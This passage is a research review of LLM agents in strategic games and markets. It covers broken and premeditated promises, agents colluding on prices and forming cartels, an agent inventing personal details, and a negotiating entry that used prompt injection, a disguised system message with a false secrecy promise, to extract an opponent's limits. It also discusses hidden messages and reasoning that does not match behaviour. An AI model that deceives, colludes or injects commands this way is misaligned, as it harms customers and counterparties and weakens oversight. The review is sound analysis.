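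The threat of punishment made agents keep nearly all their promises, but it didn't make them trustworthy at the end. An agent that keeps 998 of 1,000 promises may still break the two that matter most. The threat isn't completely stable either, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so an agent can gain by leaving it to others.

### General-purpose models play Diplomacy

CICERO and Kramár's agents were built for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game without special training. They measured promise-keeping for four models in eight games each, with the tested model always playing France.

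One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy judged whether France kept each promise in its next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises broken.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| To attack together | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
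| Not to attack | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To stay out of the way | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |

Across all types of promise, the share broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. Kimi promised joint attacks much more often than the other models, but this explains little of the difference. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi would still have broken about 48%.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would limit their strategic freedom, and break the ones that would limit it most. Inaction and mistakes could also explain the pattern. A player can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. With the simplest instructions, Mistral Small told its units to hold in 58.9% of its orders. Keeping a promise of support requires one particular valid order. The game rejected 6–14% of the tested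 models' orders, and support orders were especially error-prone, so many of the broken support promises may be mistakes.

The harness keeps a private strategic diary for each model, which could help separate mistakes from plans, but the published rates come only from comparing messages with orders. The judging is also rough. On 50 test messages, GPT-4o agreed with itself 84% of the time across different randomness settings, and runs of the same model may misread a message in the same way.

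Another result is weak evidence that promises can restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same when players could negotiate, but o3 did clearly better than Kimi K2 when no player could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies, but this is a guess because they didn't track o3's promises.

### Announce a move, then choose

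Simpler games make errors less likely and let researchers record the agent's plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3 points. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to 16, so that diner gets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 and the others get 1.8. If everyone switches, each gets 2. A diner therefore gains by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one.

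In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games of this sort. They told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, with rates ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That figure needs careful interpretation because the models hadn't made the promises themselves. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible player would make. The instructions also told the models to maximize their payout and gave them no reason to value keeping their word. The study shows more clearly which promises models break. They broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of the time when their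 gain would come at the group's expense.

Models broke a promise in a way that helped neither themselves nor the group in 19.3% of the cases where this was possible. Some of these breaks look like arithmetic mistakes, such as catching so many fish that a shared lake collapses. Others may be bets that someone else would break a promise. For most broken promises, the model's explanation showed little or no sign that it was breaking its word. But the models were prompted only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it.

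In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, they planned privately, took turns announcing a move, and then chose their actual moves. A broken promise counts as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
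| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, each player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others tends to hurt the player who does it. A single "honesty rate" for a model would hide most of this variation.

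Where agents broke promises most often, over 90% of the breaks were premeditated. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in that game, and in most cases it changed its mind after hearing the other agents. These labels rely on what the models wrote, which may not be what drove their choices. The planning prompt also asked agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

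Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the most the group could earn. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but in the more common way, by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. They earned 2 points each.

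Some agents became more honest with experience, but not more cooperative. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, nearly all of them at first said they would order the cheap option and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive one. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2.

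Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to act on what others announced. In a group with four Claude agents, a single Llama agent earned 0.02 points per round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive option, these payoffs mean that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. A negotiating agent that treats announcements as commitments can therefore lose heavily to agents that treat them as non-binding, and in this game Llama did not correct the mistake even with ten rounds of evidence.

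### Distrust that doesn't help

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether agents do better when they keep an explicit score of who is reliable. Their setting builds on work by Abdelnabi and colleagues.

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted *scoreable games*, a teaching exercise in which several parties negotiate over several issues and each has private points for every option. One party proposes a deal, the others support it or suggest changes for a fixed number of rounds, and the proposer then picks the final deal. The deal succeeds if enough parties get more than their private minimum. Some versions include a greedy or hostile party. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that models of GPT-4's class showed meaningful negotiating ability in these games, though a later reproduction found that such results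 can depend on the model and set-up.

In those games, each negotiation is separate from the others. Sarker and colleagues had the same five parties negotiate 20 times over different projects. Each project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a deal, and the rest vote on it. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, and the parties have 15 rounds to reach one.

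One party is secretly an adversary whose goal is for every negotiation to fail, but it must give plausible reasons for its votes. The other four are honest, and one or two of them are "hard bargainers", told to hold out for more than their minimum. Every project has at least seven deals that all four honest parties could accept, so they never need the adversary's vote.

After each negotiation, every agent scored the others' trustworthiness from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The scores were all that carried over to the next project. The researchers compared three methods:

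- *Counting evidence.* The agent reports good and bad behavior, such as confirmed compromises or unexplained reversals, and a formula turns the counts into a score. Three good observations and one bad give (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. Older evidence gradually counts for less.
- *A fixed rubric.* The agent combines five measures of obstruction, including how often a party casts a deciding "no" and how often its votes contradict its stated priorities. The new score is 70% the old one and 30% the latest rating, so a rating of 0.2 lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.41.
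- *The agent's own criteria.* The agent decides what matters, and the score updates in the same way.

With two hard bargainers, agents gave the adversary the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation, whichever method they used. Counting evidence was the most reliable method across models.

But agreement barely improved unless the researchers also told agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. "Own scores" come from the agent's own criteria, and the last two rows are controls with uninformative scores.

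| What the agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Own scores | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Own scores and advice | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| All scores 0.5, and advice | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |

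The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with written reasoning because the other models either agreed almost every time anyway or often accepted deals below their own minimum. None of the gains from scores alone was statistically reliable.

Sarker and colleagues call the lost deals the *trust-agreement gap*, which is the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores, under any instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but trying one gives a minimum for the gap, so they took scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and replayed the negotiations with advice. Agreement rose because the agents began using information they already had. With one hard bargainer, it rose from 35.5% to 66.0% for scores based on counting, from 37.0% to 65.0% for the rubric, and from 45.0% to 61.5% for the agents'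 own criteria.

The voting explains much of the failure. A deal passes with one "no" but fails with two, so if the adversary is sure to reject it, a "no" from any honest party defeats it. Hard bargainers often concluded instead that their vote made no difference. One Gemini agent wrote that the distrusted party would probably reject, so the deal would fail "regardless of my vote". In about 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers, a deal that suited every honest party failed because one of them joined the adversary in rejecting it. That honest party recognized in only 0.8% of cases that its vote was decisive.

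Holding out for a better deal can be the right choice. Suppose an offer is worth 77 points to an agent, failure is worth 67, and the agent hopes for a deal worth 92. If the agent would get at most 67 points without the better deal, holding out is the better choice only if its chance of getting that deal is above 40%. A known adversary lowers that chance, because the better deal would also need the vote of every other honest agent.

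With advice, Grok agents more often reasoned that the adversary would keep blocking and that they should settle with the parties they trusted. Gemini agents identified the adversary more accurately under their own criteria, but ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74–94% of their deciding rejections. Different advice might work better for them.

The adversary in these games obstructed from the start, so it was easy to identify. An adversary that behaved like Kramár's tuned deviator, cooperating on 19 projects and then blocking the one that mattered, would enter the last negotiation with an excellent score.

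## When does talk between agents become collusion?

Keeping a promise can hurt other people. If two rice sellers promise each other not to cut their prices and both keep their word, their customers pay more. Economists call this *collusion*, which means keeping prices above the level that competition would produce. It is *explicit* if the sellers agree on it and *tacit* if they get there just by watching each other's prices. In both cases the sellers have a commitment problem, because each would earn more by undercutting the other.

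### Two shops on one street

Suppose two shops buy the same rice for $1.00 a bag. Every day, 100 customers each buy one bag from the cheaper shop, as long as the price is no more than $2.00. If the prices are equal, each shop gets half the customers. If both shops charge $2.00, each makes a profit of $50 a day. If one drops its price to $1.99, it gets every customer and makes $99. If the shops compete on only one day, each has reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $1.00 and neither makes much.

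If they compete every day, each can follow a simple rule: charge $2.00 as long as both shops always have, and charge $1.00 forever once either has cut its price. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*. Whether it works depends on the *discount factor* δ, which is what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth today, allowing for the chance that there is no tomorrow. Sticking to $2.00 is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

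Undercutting is worth almost $100 today and nothing afterwards, so the high price lasts if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which requires δ to be at least 1/2. Keeping the high price is worth $500 when δ is 0.9 but only about $83 when δ is 0.4, so in the second case both shops undercut.

The threat needs no binding commitment, though one could make a cartel more stable. A shop whose rival charges $1.00 can't do better by charging anything else, so it has no reason to back out of the price war. But each shop has to believe the threat beforehand. Collusion is harder with more sellers. Each of n shops gets 1/n of the profit but can take nearly all of it by cheating, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for five shops.

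### What a message can add

The threshold would be the same if the shops charged $1.50, because the profit from cheating shrinks along with the profit from cooperating. Patient shops could therefore settle on any price from $1.00 to $2.00. If they can talk, they can name a price instead of having to find one by trial and error.

Shops that can talk can also specify an unequal split of customers. If one shop has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the less patient shop will cheat on an equal split, but not if it gets at least 60% of the customers. The two are unlikely to settle on that split without discussing it.

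Messages can also announce a punishment or clear up a misunderstanding. If one shop sells off some stale rice at $1.60, the other may take this for cheating and, if it follows a grim trigger strategy, never return to the high price. A message such as "Just clearing old stock, back to $2.00 on Monday" could prevent that.

This is all still cheap talk. A patient shop may mean it when it says "I'll charge $2.00", but a shop that plans to undercut would say the same, like the hunter who promises to hunt stag and goes after rabbits. Forgiveness can also encourage cheating. If an apology always restored the high price the next day, a shop could earn $99 by cheating and then return to earning $50.

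### Pricing without conversation

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models reach high prices without exchanging messages. Their two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so a price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

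where the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. If each seller chooses its best price against the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 per round. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each product.

If its rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92, a seller can earn about 41 in one round by charging 1.66, which is about 7 more than it would earn by matching the rival. But it then loses about 11.5 in every later round if the rival goes back to competitive pricing for good. The sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.39.

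Each run had 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Nobody told it the demand formula or that its rival was a machine. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The profit wording repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The undercutting wording added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the profit wording also answered that lower prices sell more, so the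 two wordings differed in emphasis.

| Case | Average price | Average profit per seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| The same, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Fish and colleagues found that giving agents a preference for earlier profit barely changed prices, although in theory it should reduce collusion. Agents with this preference were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

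They ran GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort in February 2026, two years after the main experiment. Its average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but its average profit was about 43% of the way. The median profit was higher, at 29.19, so some poor runs pulled the average down.

### Are the agents afraid of price wars?

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes to find out why GPT-4 kept its prices up. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents given the profit wording wrote most of them.

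That is about one sentence in 400, and a model's notes may not reflect what drives its prices. So the researchers also rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When the researchers made the same deletion but inserted a sentence about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. Because the deletion was the same in both cases, the difference shows that the inserted words affected the price.

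The effect is small compared with the 0.22 by which GPT-4's price exceeded the competitive price with the undercutting wording. It shows that worrying about a price war can raise an agent's price, but not that a price cut would actually start one.

Fish and colleagues looked at how each agent's price followed its rival's. With the profit wording, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower in one round went with an agent's own price being about 0.01 lower in the next. With the undercutting wording, the response was about a fifth as large. This fits agents punishing each other's price cuts, but a seller that cares only about today's profit will also lower its price when its rival does, because its most profitable price is now lower.

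### Adding a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game in which three to eight agents have the same wholesale cost and each tries to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents started to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

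The researchers then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. This evidence is much weaker, because the article doesn't report the matched prices, the models or the number of runs. The agents paid a wholesale price of 10, and fierce competition between sellers with equal costs would also produce matching prices, just above 10. Matching at 18 would be stronger evidence of collusion.

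Private channels had a similar effect in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, where models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." In *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a two-seller market in English and Portuguese and found prices above the competitive level. Both the language and letting the agents communicate affected prices.

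Agents can propose collusion without being able to enforce it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, let small Qwen models send one message per period in a simulated financial market. The agents proposed acting together in 79% to 84% of their messages, but none threatened to punish cheating, and none reacted when the researchers made another agent cheat.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

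Tran and Yu built their study around that kind of forced cheating. They copy a market in mid-run, make one seller in the copy cut its price by 10% for one round, and compare its rival's next price in the copy with that in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A rival that only maximizes its current profit would typically have a response of around 0.4.

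Of the nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested without further training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the price cut, with a response of 1.01. It used the instructions and memory set-up from Fish and colleagues. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, 1.14 times the competitive level, was not reliably above that level. Fish and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2 come to 1.22 times the competitive profit, which is close enough that this may not be a failure to replicate. Fish and colleagues also ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds, while Tran and Yu's sessions were much shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at round 100.

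Their test does undermine the earlier evidence for punishment. A version of gpt-oss-20b that they told to care only about the current round also followed its rival's past prices, at about twice the rate of GPT-4. Talk of price wars isn't reliable evidence either, because several weaker models wrote about retaliating but never did.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the model's last price, and the other repeatedly undercut it. After either kind of training, two copies of the model facing each other charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their prices alone would not have shown which rival they had trained against. But copies trained against the price-copier ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting them would have been profitable. Copies trained against the undercutter matched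 the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

The same doubt applies to older pricing programs that learn by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms that a one-round price cut loses money against 92% of them, a loss researchers had taken as a sign of punishment. But the most profitable way of cheating would have gained 17.5% on average, and the programs kept prices high because they never tried it.

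### Are high prices just bad pricing?

These results support a common objection that the agents may not be colluding but simply don't know how to price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found clear cases of this in markets with four sellers. Each seller used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or a small DeepSeek model, all cheap models run with little or no reasoning. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows profit averaged over 20 runs, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

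| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged the most and earned less than sellers who competed would have, because their prices had driven customers away. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. The agents also seldom punished undercutting; after round 30, Gemini and Claude answered a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five.

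To help rule out incompetence as the cause of high prices, researchers have checked whether some of these agents can price well. Fish and colleagues first tested several models as monopolists and chose GPT-4 because it did best. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their agents, based on DeepSeek-R1, came within 5% of the right price both as monopolists and in one-round competition. Two of these agents charged 22% more than the competitive price when both were instructed to value the long run, but about the competitive price when both were instructed to care only about the present, a difference that incompetence alone wouldn't explain.

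The reason for a high price matters when choosing a remedy, even though customers pay the same amount whatever the reason. A better model might fix bad pricing, but it could also turn an accidental cartel into a deliberate one.

### Different sellers and richer markets

Most experiments put the same model on both sides, and two copies of a model may find it easy to predict each other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) offers a theory of how a shared model can lead two sellers to collude. But similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

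Keppo and colleagues varied one difference at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about the market | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers had unequal patience or unequal data, as the grim-trigger model predicts. An impatient seller is more tempted to cheat, and a seller who can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut. The rise in collusion with three sellers is harder to explain with that model, though the fall with four and five fits it.

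Lee's mixed markets suggest that using different models is not enough to prevent collusion. Overall, prices in these markets were about as collusive as in single-model markets. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek produced more collusion than the average of the two models' own markets, because Gemini opened with high prices and stopped cutting them early. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than average.

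The set-up around the model can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reproduced Fish and colleagues' high prices, then made competition much tougher by having the sellers offer identical goods, as in the two-shop example. Prices dropped but stayed above cost. They fell close to the competitive level when the agents saw only summaries of past results and chose a mix of prices for each block of 25 or 50 rounds. The information the agents saw seemed to be the main reason, because in further tests, hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices far more than changing how the agent stated its price.

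So the general finding is fairly robust, but the size of the effect isn't. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random swings in demand, gave one seller a better product, or gave the sellers different instructions. But none of these markets has new sellers entering, large buyers who haggle, or a human manager who overrules the agent. The field evidence concerns older software. In German petrol retailing, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in places with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

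### Where the law draws the line

US law treats explicit and tacit collusion differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, so rival sellers who agree on a price floor break the law even if they later cheat on the agreement. Sellers who watch each other and keep prices high without agreeing to do so generally don't break the law. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court called tacit coordination "not in itself unlawful". It would be hard to ban because a judge can order competitors to stop discussing prices but can hardly order them to ignore prices that everyone can see.

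An agreement doesn't have to be put into words, however. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter demanding minimum ticket prices, and each copy named all eight recipients. Nobody could show that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other, but they went along with it, and the Supreme Court upheld the inference that they had an agreement. A hint that a speaker could plausibly deny may still help to prove an agreement if rivals act on it.

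An invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 1982 the president of American Airlines phoned his counterpart at Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20%. Braniff's president, who recorded the call, didn't agree, so there was no price-fixing agreement to prosecute. An appeals court ruled in 1984 that the proposal could still count as an attempt to monopolize.

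The Federal Trade Commission can also challenge such invitations as an unfair method of competition. In 2006 it challenged remarks that Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, made on a public call with investors. According to the Commission, the company had described the prices it would charge and warned that the price war would resume if its rival kept going after Valassis's customers. Announcing a punishment in this way helps a cartel. Valassis settled the case.

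EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the EU's treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors may not replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they have made no definite deal. They may still adapt to what they see rivals do. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it.

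In Anthropic's game, the price floors the agents agreed on over the private channel look like explicit collusion, while matching prices seen on a public board looks like lawful parallel conduct. A message on the board such as "Anyone selling below 15 this month is only hurting themselves" would fall between the two. It could be read as innocent market commentary, but its obvious use is to invite others to raise prices.

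Nobody has settled whose agreement it would be. The Sherman Act covers conspiracies between firms or people, and a principal may never have read what its agent wrote. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability by pointing out that an algorithm set its prices, so an agent that makes an explicit deal would probably get its principal into legal trouble in Europe. A case would be much harder to prosecute in either the United States or Europe if two agents reached high prices without communicating, after their principals had each asked only for profit.

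### How authorities approach pricing agents

According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the US Justice Department's antitrust division stressed in the third quarter of 2026 that long-standing Sherman Act principles cover conduct carried out through new technology. Daniel Glad, a division official, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

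That advice reflects the division's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged in 2024 that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to do this. In the same quarter of 2026, the division reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a court let a group of states continue with their own claims. In cases like this, the authorities can point to people who chose to put private data into a shared system. They can't do so when agents see only public prices and don't communicate, though another Justice Department official, quoted by Keppo and colleagues, has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

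France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined competition among suppliers and users of AI agents more generally in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*.

Language models can write out their reasoning, unlike older software, but investigators can't rely on that reasoning alone to detect collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with the patterns in their actual prices, in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model wrote openly about its aim to cooperate but gave a poor account of what its prices depended on. In the three-seller market, GPT-5 accurately described which rivals it was responding to and still charged more than the competitive price, so an accurate explanation doesn't show that prices are competitive. Agents may also be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking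 text, so a log with no visible sign of collusion wouldn't rule out an agreement.

Asking the model beforehand is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it wouldn't and that price-fixing was illegal. A shopkeeper could rely on that answer in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level.

An authority that held sellers responsible for silent collusion would still have to choose which of them to blame. The obvious candidate is the seller that leads prices upward, but that seller may not profit the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually led, while the DeepSeek and Claude sellers priced a few cents below it and took a larger share of the profit.

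## What changes when people are involved?

In most of the experiments so far, language models negotiated with each other, and nobody lost money if they bargained badly. In real use, a principal bears the consequences of the deals an agent makes. The other party may also be a person, who can take offense, grow suspicious or go to court.

### Trading on a colleague's behalf

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees in Project Deal, the experiment mentioned earlier. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a market on the company's Slack. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

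Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged their goods according to the 186 deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Anthropic notes that these figures cover only completed deals and may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

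The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But a seller can reasonably call $38 fair for a broken bike and still have missed out on $27. Anthropic also asked people to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, that split is consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong one.

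One agent invented personal details. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, it blamed a slow reply on "moving into my new place" and said it had acquired a chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. This fiction did no harm, but a seller's agent could write, "I'm moving on Friday, so it has to go today." That might make a buyer hurry, and the seller might never learn that the agent had written it.

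The volunteers in Anthropic's experiment worked for an AI company and traded with colleagues they would meet at the handover. They had little reason to want an agent that misled people. Strangers with more money at stake might want one, so the experiment can't show how often agents would deceive in an ordinary market.

### What the principal asks for

Some of the employees asked their agents to be friendly, while one wrote, "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gain shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

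This adjustment removes something a principal can control, since naming a high asking price is itself a way to bargain hard. The result therefore suggests that the numbers in an agent's instructions matter more than the tone, which fits Liang and Xu's finding about patience levels. However, the employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be aggressive may have differed in other ways. Liang and Xu also cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which differences between the people writing the instructions carried over into the deals and grew.

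MIT researchers ran a much larger test of instructions as a competition. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents then bargained with one another over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and a job offer, so people shaped the negotiations without taking part in them. The first report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives the total in the published version as more than 180,000.

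Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Warm agents reached more deals and left their opponents more satisfied. When they reached a deal, they took less for themselves, while dominant agents took more. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents' additional deals more than made up for the worse terms.

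For example, suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 45 points from each deal, while a ruthless agent closes half of its negotiations and earns 60 points from each deal. The warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation, and the ruthless agent averages 30. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for "ruthless tactics", had this problem because its opponents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" did better. Its instructions were to build rapport above all and to use what it learned to get as much value as it could.

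Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness. The competition also can't show that warmth alone caused the better results, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in general.

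The entry that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on a lie its author had written. It sent its opponent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking for three offers that ranged from the opponent's opening price to its "best and final" one. The message falsely promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Slipping commands into text that another model will read is called *prompt injection*. Here it exposed the opponent's limit directly, so Inject+Voss didn't have to infer it from ordinary offers. Opponents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. A person would probably have recognized the request as a trick.

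### A person across the table

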